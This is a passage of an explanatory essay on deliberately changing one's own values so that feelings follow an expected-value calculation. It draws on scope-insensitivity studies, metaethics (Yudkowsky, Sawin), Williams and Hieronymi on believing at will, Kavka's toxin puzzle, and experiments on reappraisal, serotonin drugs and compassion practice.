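# Changing one's own values so that future feelings follow a calculation, in people and in artificial agents

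## What does it mean to make one's feelings follow a calculation?

Deliberate value change is an attempt by an agent, human or artificial, to change what it believes is right, what it cares about or how it tends to feel. People often attempt it in small ways, such as when they try to resent a sibling less or to feel for strangers some of what they feel for friends. It is harder when someone has settled on a way of calculating what is best, usually by adding up expected benefits, and finds that her feelings conflict with the result. She could act on the calculation and put up with the feelings, or she could try to change herself so that her future feelings match it.

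A donor feels as strongly about one endangered child as about a thousand, and she can fund only one of two projects. A hospital could operate on one child, with a 90 percent chance of saving her life. A vaccination campaign could save a thousand children who will otherwise die, but it has only a 1 percent chance of going ahead. Multiplying means judging each option by the number of people affected, times the value at stake for each, times the probability, regardless of how one feels about it. If each child's life has a value of 1, the hospital scores 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the campaign scores 1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 10. By this measure, the campaign is about eleven times better.

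Now suppose she decides by her feelings. She feels the same concern, of strength F, for the one child as for the thousand. If she discounts that concern by the chance of success, the hospital gets 0.9F and the campaign 0.01F, so she favors the hospital by ninety to one.

It would not be enough for her to feel somewhat more about larger groups. Suppose her concern has strength 1 for one child and gains 1 with every tenfold increase, so that it reaches 4 for a thousand. If both gifts were certain to work, she would now pick the campaign. With the real odds she compares 0.9 with 0.04 and still picks the hospital. For her feelings to agree with multiplying in every gamble of this kind, they have to grow in strict proportion to the number of children. (She could get by with less if she had a single feeling about each whole option, odds included, and those feelings merely ranked the options in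 the right order. But that also takes a sensitivity to numbers that she lacks.)

### Do people's feelings really ignore numbers?

The classic evidence comes from a survey about birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine contingent valuation, a method that puts a price on things without a market by asking people what they would pay for them. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a test of the method on migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. At two malls in Georgia, 1,205 shoppers completed a questionnaire in May and June 1991. Each received one of three versions at random, in which covering the ponds with wire nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Respondents stated the most their household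 would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the flyway, as respondents read it | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

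If payments had grown in proportion to the number of birds, the $80 would have become $8,000. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations from $132 to $187, and none of the statistical comparisons between the three groups found a significant difference. A companion experiment on oil spills produced much the same result. Desvousges later wrote that he was surprised, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

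Economists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that the payment does not grow with the size of the thing paid for. The finding calls for some caution. The researchers set aside 29 percent of the bird answers, mostly because respondents gave no number or gave a zero in protest at the question. Anyone who went by the percentages saw almost no difference between 2,000 birds and 20,000. Kevin Boyle, a co-author of the study, points out in his foreword to the 2010 edition that each respondent saw only one version, whereas shoppers can compare a small quantity with a large one. Exxon paid for the work while facing a damages claim that might rest on surveys of this kind, though Boyle says the company put no pressure on the team.

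A reader of *Scope insensitivity*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and its errors), objected that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans doesn't have the million dollars she would need to save a hundred thousand at the same rate. Limited budgets explain why nobody should expect people to offer $8,000, but they do much less to explain why the median stayed at $25, since most households could have paid twice that.

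No one appears to have repeated the bird survey itself, but economists have run many tests of the same type. The results are mixed, and some, unlike the bird survey's, show people offering more money to protect more wildlife. Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, answered critics who thought such tests were rare by counting more than thirty that used independent samples. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) reports that separate groups of respondents offered more for a larger set of endangered species, while people who answered both questions did not. Boyle's point about comparison would suggest the reverse. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic, and their baseline analysis was ambiguous.

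All of these studies measure stated payments, but the donor's problem is her feelings. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, measured feelings more directly, through self-reports and bodily signs, and concluded that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life. They could reverse the decline by describing several lives as a unit. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* suggests that emotion works rather like an on/off switch, which responds to images and stories but barely to numbers. That fits an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich, described in *Frozen by stress*. When the presentation was emotional, people offered similar sums for one panda and for four.

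The most recent study, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026), measured payments and brain activity in the same 25 people. Participants first imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. On average they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain, £2,972 per person to save five, £721 per person to save thirty-two and £7.04 per person to save 10,812. The total for the largest group was about £76,000, roughly six times the amount given to save one person, for almost eleven thousand times as many lives. The spending cap must have held down the largest totals, but it can't explain why the total rose by only about £1,700 between one life and five, because hardly anyone reached the cap at that stage.

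In the scanner, the same people read headlines about real groups in mortal danger, mixed with notices that they might lose credits in a lottery. Their brain responses to the possible loss of credits grew with the number of credits. As the number of lives at risk grew, responses shrank for lives in Britain, and rose and then fell for lives abroad. The sample of 25 people was small, and a brain signal is only an indirect sign of what somebody feels.

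Psychologists also long held that people give more to one identified victim than to victims who appear only as statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known 2007 study of this effect, and that attempt found no effect. This is a reason for some caution about the whole literature, although the study tested the effect of identifying a victim rather than the effect of the number of victims. The evidence on numbers supports the moderate claim that concern usually grows far more slowly than the number at risk, and sometimes does not grow at all. The donor's exact indifference between one and a thousand is therefore a simplification, but she still disagreed with multiplying and chose the hospital under the more generous pattern, in which her concern rose from 1 to 4.

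### "Shut up and multiply"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined a slogan for people in her position: "shut up and multiply". LessWrong's older page *Shut up and multiply* reproduces the passage it comes from, in which he writes that someone's comfort or discomfort with a plan "isn't even a feather in the scales" compared with a human life. The page calls it a key skill to trust the mathematics even when it feels wrong.

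The best-known and most disputed application compares one person suffering fifty years of torture with an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Multiplying harm by the number of people implies that the specks are worse, because even the slightest harm outweighs any single harm if enough people suffer it. Most people feel that the torture is worse. Some defend multiplying by arguing that these feelings are circular. Replacing the one torture victim with a million people who each suffer very slightly less seems worse. Repeating this kind of step eventually leads to an astronomical number of people with dust specks. Someone who agrees that every step makes things worse, but still prefers the specks to the torture, therefore has circular preferences. Two uncomfortable but not absurd ways to avoid this circle are to reject some step in the series or to deny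 that tiny harms to different people add up to a large one.

The slogan's defenders have since narrowed it. The current LessWrong entry reserves it for cases where one can tell that the intuition has probably gone wrong and the calculation has not. Where that is unclear, the entry advises people to do the mathematics, let it inform their gut feeling, and then go with that feeling, at least until they have more experience.

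The donor has good reason to multiply. Her calculation is short, and her two answers differ because human feeling is insensitive to numbers, which is a known weakness. But the result also depends on the figure of 1 percent. If somebody in the campaign's fundraising office made that figure up, her reluctance may reflect a sound suspicion of it, which the calculation doesn't take into account.

Either way, the slogan is advice about what to do. If the donor follows it, she sends her money to the campaign, even though this may continue to feel wrong.

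### Sawin's question

In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a 2011 LessWrong post, the mathematician Will Sawin says that what he cares about is an emotional matter. Accepting that multiplying is correct therefore gives him no reason to predict that he will come to care a thousand times as much about a thousand people as about one. Similarly, someone who measures the two lines in a visual illusion and finds them equal still sees one as longer. Sawin could expect his feelings to follow multiplication only if he expected to modify himself, and he would make that change only because he believed it was right.

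So a belief about what is right comes first, then an act of self-modification, then the new feelings. The new feelings can't persuade him to make the change, because he doesn't have them yet. The general version is the prior-judgment claim, which holds that an agent deliberately changes its values only if it already judges the change right. Some cases seem to contradict it and need separate treatment. The claim matters here because it gives moral belief a role that feeling supposedly can't fill.

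The passage is a small part of an argument in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Sawin argues that statements about what one ought to do are not reducible to statements about the physical world. He was replying to *No-Nonsense Metaethics* (2011), a series by another LessWrong author, lukeprog, that defends a naturalistic account, which treats morality as part of the natural world.

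Both rest on Yudkowsky's own theory, which he set out in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He begins with a simple machine for saving children. It marks every situation that leads to a child's survival, traces the marks back to actions it can take, and takes a marked action. For this machine, "should" means only "leads to a child living". For a human being, Yudkowsky says, the word stands for a much larger computation, which includes questions about who survives, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives, as well as the moral arguments that would sway the person if she heard them. The output of such a computation can be a plain fact without being an extra ingredient of the world, just as seventeen apples divided by five leave a remainder of 2 even though the remainder is not a physical part of the apples.

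On Yudkowsky's account, it can be true that the donor should care more about the thousand even though she doesn't, because her present values only approximate the ones she would hold after hearing all the arguments. On Sawin's account, a complete physical description of her, including her computation and its output, would establish what she would conclude after hearing all the arguments, but it would not be a statement of what she ought to do. A critic of Sawin might ask what makes an ought-statement true if nothing physical does, and how anyone could find out. A critic of Yudkowsky might ask whether two people with different computations are disagreeing when one says "should" and the other says "should not".

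Despite their differences, both accounts distinguish what the donor cares about now from what is right. If "right" meant "whatever I care about at present", her indifference to numbers could not be a mistake, and none of her moral beliefs could count against it.

### What exactly would she be changing?

"Making one's feelings follow a calculation" can describe changes to quite different parts of a person. In the donor's case there are four candidates:

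- Her moral beliefs, which are judgments that something is right, wrong, good or bad, and which reasons can support or undermine. She may believe that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one.
- Her values, meaning what she cares about for its own sake, as her choices and feelings show. She wants children to live, and not because of anything further that she gets out of it.
- Her emotional dispositions, the standing tendencies to feel a certain way, and with a certain strength, in a certain kind of situation. Hers produce the same pang for one child as for a thousand.
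- Her decision procedure, the rule that takes in the facts of a choice and returns what to do. At the moment she gives wherever the pang, discounted by the odds, is strongest.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A donor who takes Yudkowsky's advice changes her decision procedure but keeps her emotional dispositions. She pays for the campaign and still thinks about the child in the hospital. Another donor might be fully persuaded that a thousand deaths are a thousand times worse than one, yet keep giving out of habit to whatever causes her the sharpest pang, so only her belief has changed. A third might come to feel much more about large disasters after living through one, without ever forming a view about multiplying. Her feelings have changed, but she has not modified herself, because self-modification requires intending to change one's own later beliefs, values, feelings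 or way of deciding.

Values are the hardest of the four to define. Suppose the donor gives by multiplication for twenty years, at real sacrifice, and the pang never grows. She values the thousand more than the one if we judge by her choices, but not if we judge by her feelings. Sawin calls what he cares about an emotional matter, which places values close to feelings. For someone who thinks that way, twenty years of correct donations would not complete the change in her values. Someone who gives more weight to choices could say that she changed her values long ago and that only an emotional disposition has yet to change. The evidence on scope insensitivity cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns how people feel and what they say they would pay, and whether feelings or choices should count as caring is a question about the concept.

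### Is a moral judgment a belief or a way of caring?

The list treats moral beliefs and values as separate, but one long-standing view in metaethics gives reason to doubt that they are. *What is Metaethics?*, an early post in lukeprog's series, distinguishes asking what is right from asking what people think is right. A further question is what state of mind someone is in when she judges that an act is right.

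One answer, which philosophers call cognitivism, is that the donor has a belief. Her judgment that the thousand matter more than the one is then true or false, like a judgment about a mountain's height, and she can have good grounds for it without any particular feeling. Yudkowsky and Sawin are both cognitivists, although they disagree about what the belief is about. Cognitivists need to explain how moral judgments move people. A belief about a mountain's height doesn't by itself make anyone climb it, and it isn't obvious why a belief that giving is right should make anyone give.

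Expressivists answer that when the donor judges something right, she expresses a form of caring, such as approval, or a settled commitment to act one way and to want others to do the same. Caring is already a motive, which explains the judgment's link with action. The attitude can be calm and lasting rather than a passing pang, so the donor can sincerely judge that the thousand matter more even if she feels no stronger pang for them. Expressivists have more trouble explaining reasoning. The donor can think "if one death is bad, two are worse" without yet judging that any death is bad, so it is hard to say what attitude she expresses by the words "one death is bad" in that sentence.

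Sawin's claim that the judgment comes before the change in feelings means different things on the two views. If a moral judgment is a belief, it is a substantial claim that nobody sets out to reshape what she cares about without first holding a belief that is separate from her caring. For an expressivist, the donor's judgment that she ought to care in proportion to numbers is already a form of caring, directed at her own feelings. When she sets out to change her pang, she is using one thing she cares about to alter another, so the claim is much closer to the ordinary observation that people do nothing on purpose without some motive.

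## Can a belief or a feeling be changed by deciding to change it?

The donor who finds that her pang does not grow with the number of children might decide to feel more. If deciding were enough to change the feeling, she would have direct control over it. She has indirect control if she can do something else that later causes it to change. For example, a person can indirectly make herself blush by walking into a situation she expects to embarrass her or by thinking of an embarrassing scene. With direct control, she could blush just by deciding to, the way she can hold her breath.

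In "Deciding to Believe", reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argues that no believer of any kind could believe at will. He contrasts this with blushing. If people cannot blush at will, he says, that is only a fact about how human beings happen to be made.

### Williams's argument

Williams starts from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. To believe that it is raining is to believe that this is true, and someone who recognizes that a belief of hers is false thereby gives it up. From there he argues roughly as follows:

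1. If someone could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this.
2. Beforehand, she could hardly think of what she was about to produce as a belief, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are.
3. Afterwards, she could not take it to be true while also knowing that she had acquired it at will.
4. So each time she succeeded, she would have to believe that she had not done it.
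5. But anyone with this ability must know that she has it, and she could not know this if she had to deny every instance.

He adds a shorter argument about perception. People normally come to believe that it is raining because it is raining and their eyes are working. A state that they could produce at will would have no regular connection with the weather, so it would not be a belief about the weather. This argument seems weaker, since if a creature willed a belief only once or twice a year, nearly all of its beliefs would still have a regular connection with the facts.

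In *Controlling Attitudes*, Pamela Hieronymi (2004) accepts that Jonathan Bennett refuted the main argument with an imaginary community called Credam. Its members occasionally think it would be good to believe something they do not believe, and some of them will themselves to believe it. A Credamite who does this forgets how he came by the belief. He can do it only if the belief already had some evidence in its favor and if forgetting would not force him to rearrange his other beliefs drastically. If someone later tells him what he did, he either rejects the news or loses the belief. The argument's fifth step therefore fails, because each Credamite knows that he sometimes wills himself to believe things, although he never knows it of any belief he now has.

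*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, compares this with forgetting. I can know that I forget things, but I cannot know of a particular fact that I have forgotten it and still do not remember it. The handout also suggests that Williams could reply that forgetting is not an action, and that we may know what we are able to do only by knowing what we are doing. Even so, Andrei Buckareff reports that philosophers widely regard Williams's argument as a failure. Bennett still thought its conclusion was right. He had meant to follow his counterexample with a better argument, but he admitted at the start of his paper that he did not have one.

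Williams set moral beliefs aside and discussed only plain factual ones. If cognitivists are right that moral judgments are beliefs, the argument from truth applies equally to them. The argument from perception is harder to extend to moral judgments, because nobody literally sees that a thousand deaths are worse than one.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

If an evil demon will punish you unless you admire him for his determination to punish you, you have an excellent reason to want to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. Philosophers call such a threat the wrong kind of reason for admiration, and a bribe is another example. *Reasons Wrong and Right* (Sharadin, 2015) contrasts someone's generosity, which is a reason to admire her, with her offer to pay you for your admiration.

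It is hard to say what is wrong with such reasons. We can't separate good reasons for admiring someone from bad ones by asking whether they are facts about that person or about the benefits of admiring, because the demon's determination to punish you is a fact about the demon. Hieronymi (2005) makes this point in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, borrowing the demon from two other philosophers, and proposes that we ask instead what question a reason bears on.

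Her main example concerns a butler. A gang will kill you unless you testify convincingly that he is guilty of a crime, and you are a terrible liar. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, while the gang's threat bears on whether it would be good for you to believe he did. Finding the evidence convincing means that you already believe he is guilty. If you are convinced by the threat, you believe only that it would be useful to think him guilty, and you may then try to get yourself to think so.

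This is why, on Hieronymi's account, such reasons cannot change an attitude directly. Believing at will would mean believing for reasons that show only that the belief is worth having. You do not take those reasons to settle whether the belief is true, and you cannot settle a question for yourself with considerations you regard as irrelevant to it.

She concludes that even the Credamites do not believe at will. They make themselves believe, as we might with a pill, but without needing one. Doing this quickly does not make their believing voluntary. Cooking dinner takes many steps and is entirely voluntary, so the number of steps cannot separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

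A skeptic could reply that the Credamite decided to have a belief and instantly got it, and that it hardly matters what we call this. I think the skeptic is right about what a creature might be able to do. Hieronymi's argument allows for very fast self-manipulation, and if humans cannot do it, that is a fact about human psychology. But according to her argument, being convinced that an attitude is useful cannot by itself amount to having that attitude.

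The donor does have one kind of immediate control over what she believes. If she thinks the matter over and concludes that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one, that conclusion is her new moral belief. She could not reach it just to become a more respected philanthropist.

People can suppose something for the sake of argument simply because it will move the discussion along, but Hieronymi suspects that emotions such as admiration and resentment are more like belief. A woman who wants to resent her brother less can ask whether he really wronged her and whether the wrong still matters, and her answers may end the resentment. If the resentment is ruining her sleep, that is also a good reason to be rid of it, but she cannot forgive him for that reason. She would have to treat the resentment as a kind of ailment, perhaps with a drug. This extension to emotions is more tentative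 than the account of belief because someone would have to work out which questions lie behind admiration, envy or fear, which Hieronymi grants is a delicate task.

### What happens if someone pays you to intend, or to care?

Beliefs might be a special case, since they aim at truth and intentions do not. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you don't have to drink it to be paid.

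Kavka puts no price on the illness, so suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid it. The possible results are then:

| | You drink | You do not drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You intended to drink at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, you can't change which row you are in. In either row, you are $10,000 better off if you don't drink the toxin. You can work this out before midnight, so you expect not to drink it. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink it, and at most, Kavka says, you intend to form that intention.

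You would gladly drink the toxin if drinking it earned the money, because you would still come out $990,000 ahead. You could secure the intention by giving yourself a separate reason to drink, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. That leaves you trying to force the intention by muttering "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches.

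Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an inner command that you can give yourself whenever you like. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, just as the gang's threat gives you a reason to believe the butler is guilty but no evidence that he is. Kavka says that you cannot form the intention, or would have extreme difficulty doing so. *On the Rationalist* (2009) attributes to him the stronger claim that you cannot form the intention and cannot win the money.

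Intentions are sometimes easier to form on request than beliefs. Hieronymi imagines a laboratory with an intention detector, in which a researcher asks you to intend to drink a glass of water. You just drink the water, because you know that deciding to drink will produce the intention. The usefulness of the intention gives you a reason to drink, and since water is harmless, you have no reason to change your mind once the detector has registered the intention. Belief has no equally easy case. If someone offers you a dollar to believe that the number of stars is even, you can't do it, even though you have no evidence against it. This difference gives some support to *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, which denies that reasons to believe and reasons to intend are similar in this respect.

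Now suppose the billionaire offers the donor a million dollars if, at midnight, she cares a thousand times as much about a thousand children as about one. If she plans to return to her old level of concern at 10 a.m., it is doubtful that she values the thousand at all, for much the same reason that someone who plans to change her mind about doing something does not intend to do it. Even if she is willing to change permanently, the money has no bearing on whether the thousand children matter more. She may have excellent reasons to think that they do, but she had those before the offer, and they did not change the pang she felt. The money can at most give her a reason to look for a method of changing it.

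### Why a correct sum can leave a feeling unchanged

Feelings can depend on what people believe about the world. A hiker who mistakes a coiled rope for a snake is afraid, and her fear usually fades once she sees that it is a rope. Someone who dreams that her dead brother is alive is happy until she wakes. In both cases, evidence against the belief also undermines the feeling.

Philosophers say that an emotion is fitting when its object deserves it. According to a review of *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a fearsome thing is one that merits fear, whether or not it frightens anybody. On this view, whether an emotion is fitting is also separate from whether it is moral to feel it. A sexist joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. *Rational Sentimentalism* uses the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding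 that the joke isn't funny because it is wrong to laugh.

The donor could commit the same fallacy in reverse by treating a moral reason to want stronger feelings as evidence that they are fitting. If people felt more for larger groups, they would probably give money where it saves more lives. But like the demon's threat, this shows only that the feelings would be good to have. To show that they would be fitting, she has to argue that the deaths of a thousand children merit more grief or concern than the death of one.

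Most people would accept that argument. Many philosophers also hold that a fitting emotion must have the right strength as well as the right object, so a small danger calls for only a little fear. On that view, her flat response may well be a mistake. She can see all this and still feel the same pang.

One reason is that the donor's calculation corrects her comparison of the two projects without correcting anything she believes about any child. She already believed, correctly, that every one of these children was in danger. The hiker who discovers that the snake is a rope, by contrast, learns that what she feared was never there.

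Beliefs control feelings only loosely. Many people feel afraid on a glass floor at the top of a tower, even though they are sure it will hold. If a firm belief can fail to stop a fear, there is little reason to expect a belief about a ratio to set the exact strength of a feeling.

A person's feelings may also have too narrow a range to follow the calculation. Suppose the donor's pang for one child is a tenth of the strongest she can feel. A concern for the campaign that was a thousand times as strong would be a hundred times her maximum. She could instead feel the maximum for the campaign, but then her concern for the one child would have to fall to a thousandth of that, which she might not even notice. The ratio would then be correct, but most people would think something had gone wrong with her response to the child in the hospital.

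The sum also doesn't determine how strong any of the feelings should be, because it fixes the ratio between two values but not how much feeling goes with a value of 1. Pål-Wallin goes further in *Affective Engagement*, arguing that we express our own cares and commitments through our emotions, and that whether an emotion is fitting depends on these rather than on how accurately it represents its object. A parent's greater fear for her own child would be easy to defend on this account. But the donor could no longer prove her feelings mistaken just by pointing to the numbers, since she would first have to show that her feelings conflict with something she cares about.

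### Pascal, Aristotle and the indirect route

People can still change their attitudes indirectly, though it takes longer. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued in his *Pensées* that it is prudent to bet on the existence of God. He advised a reader who accepted this argument but still could not believe to copy people who had once been in the same position, by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came naturally. The bet is a good reason to go to church, even though it is the wrong kind of reason to believe in God.

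*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* lists churchgoing, hypnosis and turning on a light among the methods of changing a belief that nearly everyone accepts as possible. If you want to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can turn them on. You then believe it because you have made it true and can see that it is. Going to church doesn't make God exist, so if it leads someone to believe in God, it must do so by changing how he thinks and what evidence he notices.

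Aristotle had a similar idea about character. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things, much as they learn to build by building. Someone who gives generously but hates doing it is not yet generous, and the sign that practice has succeeded is that she takes pleasure in giving. She then has a *hexis*, a settled disposition. Aristotle's learner wants to feel and act differently, which is closer to what the donor wants than the belief Pascal's reader is seeking.

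J. Thomas Cook's *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* tells the story of Nick, an ambitious biology student and creationist at a small fundamentalist college. Nick sees that his creationism will ruin his career, and he does not want to spend his life pretending, so he decides to believe in evolution. He knows that people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they say and do, that they pick up beliefs from those they admire, and that what they count as evidence depends partly on the theory they start from. He therefore goes to Harvard for graduate school. Six years later he believes in evolution, remembers the whole plan, and smiles at how ignorant he used to be.

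Nick's story illustrates what indirect control requires. Unlike the person muttering about the toxin, he knew of a method, and he could roughly predict what it would do to him. The prediction matters because a method can have unwanted effects. Suppose the donor volunteers on a children's ward so that she will care more about sick children in general. She may come to care intensely about the eleven patients she meets but no more than before about a thousand strangers, which would leave her feelings further from her calculation. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably training or drugs can shift moral feelings.

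She must also be able to keep the new attitude while remembering why she adopted it. Cook tells Nick's story to answer philosophers, including, on his reading, Williams, who thought that someone could complete such a project only by forgetting or deceiving himself about what he had done. Nick remembers everything, but he has changed his standards of evidence along with his belief. He now regards his younger self's trust in scripture as the result of upbringing and social pressure, and his younger self would have said the same about Harvard's influence on him.

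Cook claims that the trick would work equally well in reverse, for a biologist who sets out to become a creationist. I find this less convincing. Nick faced social pressure in graduate school, but he also saw six years of excellent evidence for evolution, which may be why he can look back so comfortably. The biologist would have to stop being impressed by evidence that he understands very well. Williams describes a similar difficulty for a father whose son has almost certainly drowned and who thinks of asking a hypnotist to make him believe that the boy is alive. If the father wants his son to be alive, the project makes no sense, because hypnosis cannot save the son. If he only wants relief from his misery, it makes some sense, but he would also have to remove every other belief that pointed to the death, and there might be no end to them.

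Feelings should often survive the memory of how they were produced more easily than beliefs do. A musician who takes a pill for stage fright knows why she is calm and stays calm, because her calm does not depend on any claim that knowing about the pill could discredit. Admiration is less secure. If you trained yourself to admire the demon and then remembered why, you might ask whether he is admirable, and your training would not help you answer.

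The donor is in a better position than you would be with the demon. Suppose she finds a method that works, and years later she feels far more for a thousand children than for one. She remembers changing her feelings because she thought a thousand deaths were much worse than one. If she still thinks so, that memory gives her a reason to believe the children deserve her stronger concern. If she had done it for the billionaire's million, she would remember only the money and would need another reason to believe they deserve it.

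## How far can people's moral feelings be moved in practice?

The donor needs a way to change her feelings and a rough idea of what it will do to her. Psychologists have asked people to reinterpret upsetting scenes, given them drugs, trained them in compassion and argued with them. They mostly wanted to learn how moral judgment works, so the donor has to work out how their results apply to her own problem.

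The operation is 90 times as likely to succeed as the campaign, so her feelings will favor the campaign only if she cares more than 90 times as much about the thousand children as about the one. In the more generous of the two patterns she started with, she cared 4 times as much. If a treatment doubled all her feelings, her concern would be 2 for one child and 8 for a thousand. After accounting for the chances of success, she would compare 1.8 for the operation with 0.08 for the campaign and still pick the operation. Strengthening all her feelings by the same factor doesn't change this choice, so to favor the campaign she needs her concern to rise more steeply with the number of children.

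Few of the experiments varied the number of victims. Some measured what people felt, while others measured what people judged to be right, what they did, or only what they said they would do. A change in one of these often came without a change in the others.

### Reinterpreting what one sees

A medical student who feels sick at her first dissection can tell herself that the body is an anatomy lesson, and the nausea may fade. Psychologists call this reappraisal: reinterpreting a situation so that it provokes less emotion. In suppression, she would hide her nausea but still feel it.

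*Liberating Reason From the Passions* (2012), by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, describes three studies of whether reappraisal also affects moral judgment, using dilemmas designed to disgust the reader. People more inclined to reappraise made fewer judgments that simply followed their first intuition. This is a correlation, which might arise because people with calm temperaments both reappraise more and judge less hastily. In *Gut Check* (2013), Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues proposed that disgust influences liberals' moral judgments less than conservatives' because liberals reappraise it more.

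*Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes* (2013) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It reports experimental attempts to lower disgust, measured by bodily reactions as well as by what people said they felt. Reappraisal reduced disgust, but suppression did not. The reduction also carried over into moral and political judgments, at least for the length of an experiment.

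All of this work is about weakening a feeling, but the donor's concern for the thousand is already too weak. She could instead use reappraisal to weaken her concern for the child in the hospital, but it would have to fall from 1 to about 0.04, a drop of some 96 percent, before the campaign came out ahead. She might also weaken other moral feelings that she wants to keep. *Habitual Cognitive Reappraisal Was Negatively Related to Perceived Immorality* (2017) reports that people who habitually reappraise see harmful and unfair acts as less immoral, though this is another correlation.

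People may already be suppressing their feelings about large groups without noticing. According to Scientific American's *Two sources of moral behavior*, the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that people expect to feel somewhat bad about one person's suffering and extremely bad about the suffering of many, so they try to escape the feeling. On this account, the donor's flat response is partly a defense, and she might recover some concern by dropping it. When Cameron and Payne tried something similar by telling participants to let themselves experience their emotions, the participants no longer felt less for a group than for a single victim. This is encouraging because the feeling itself changed, but the instruction only removed a decline. If the donor felt the same for a thousand children as for one, she would be back to her original indifference to numbers.

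She could also try to strengthen a feeling by imagining the victims vividly. In one of the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, 1,500 people read an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Some also saw a picture of a child and then imagined in detail that child's Christmas without a present. Their average distress was 4.15 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.33 among people who only read the appeal. The difference is about half a standard deviation, although the picture may have caused part of it. The people who imagined the child's Christmas offered no more money than the others.

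Simply changing the order of the questions did raise the offers. People who rated their feelings before naming a sum offered $60 on average, while people who named the sum first offered $46. The sums were hypothetical, so this was a change in what people said they would do. It is odd that asking about distress beforehand affected the offers when increasing distress by half a standard deviation had no visible effect.

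### Drugs that change how people weigh harm

In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, a widely used antidepressant that raises levels of the chemical messenger serotonin in the brain, and asked them about moral dilemmas. In the best known of these, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. According to *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION*, people on citalopram were less likely to approve of directly killing or harming someone to save a greater number.

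This pill moved people's judgments of imaginary cases away from adding up benefits, the opposite of what the donor might have hoped for. We can't tell from the experiment whether they cared more about the man on the bridge, cared less about the five, or just felt more reluctant to push anybody.

In a later experiment, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) had people decide whether to inflict pain on themselves or on someone else in return for money. Most people dislike hurting others for money more than they dislike being hurt for it. Citalopram made participants give up more money to prevent pain, both their own and other people's. Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, weakened the usual tendency to spare others more than oneself. Both drugs changed how participants acted when the money and the pain were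 real.

*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) discusses the possibility that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something bad to follow. Modest depletion of serotonin removes this hesitation. Someone who takes citalopram, which raises serotonin, might then refuse to push the man off the bridge because she is slower to do anything with a nasty consequence, even if she cares about him no more than before.

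The two explanations lead to different predictions about the donor. She isn't proposing to hurt anyone, so if citalopram only makes people hold back from harmful acts, it may not affect her choice. If it makes people care more about every bit of suffering, it resembles the treatment that doubled all her feelings, and she still gives to the hospital. Under either explanation, a larger dose would not make her concern grow faster with the number of children. The participants also took only one dose, so we learn little about the effects of taking the drug for years.

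Some philosophers never expected pills to do much to improve people morally. John Harris and Sarah Chan, quoted in *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION*, say that the most reliable methods of moral improvement we have are education, the influence of parents and peers, example and moral reasoning.

### Practicing compassion

Compassion meditation is closer to Aristotle's idea of forming a disposition by practice. In a typical exercise, someone pictures a person she loves and wishes that person free from suffering, then does the same for a stranger, and eventually for someone she dislikes. Practitioners hope the attitude will last after the session.

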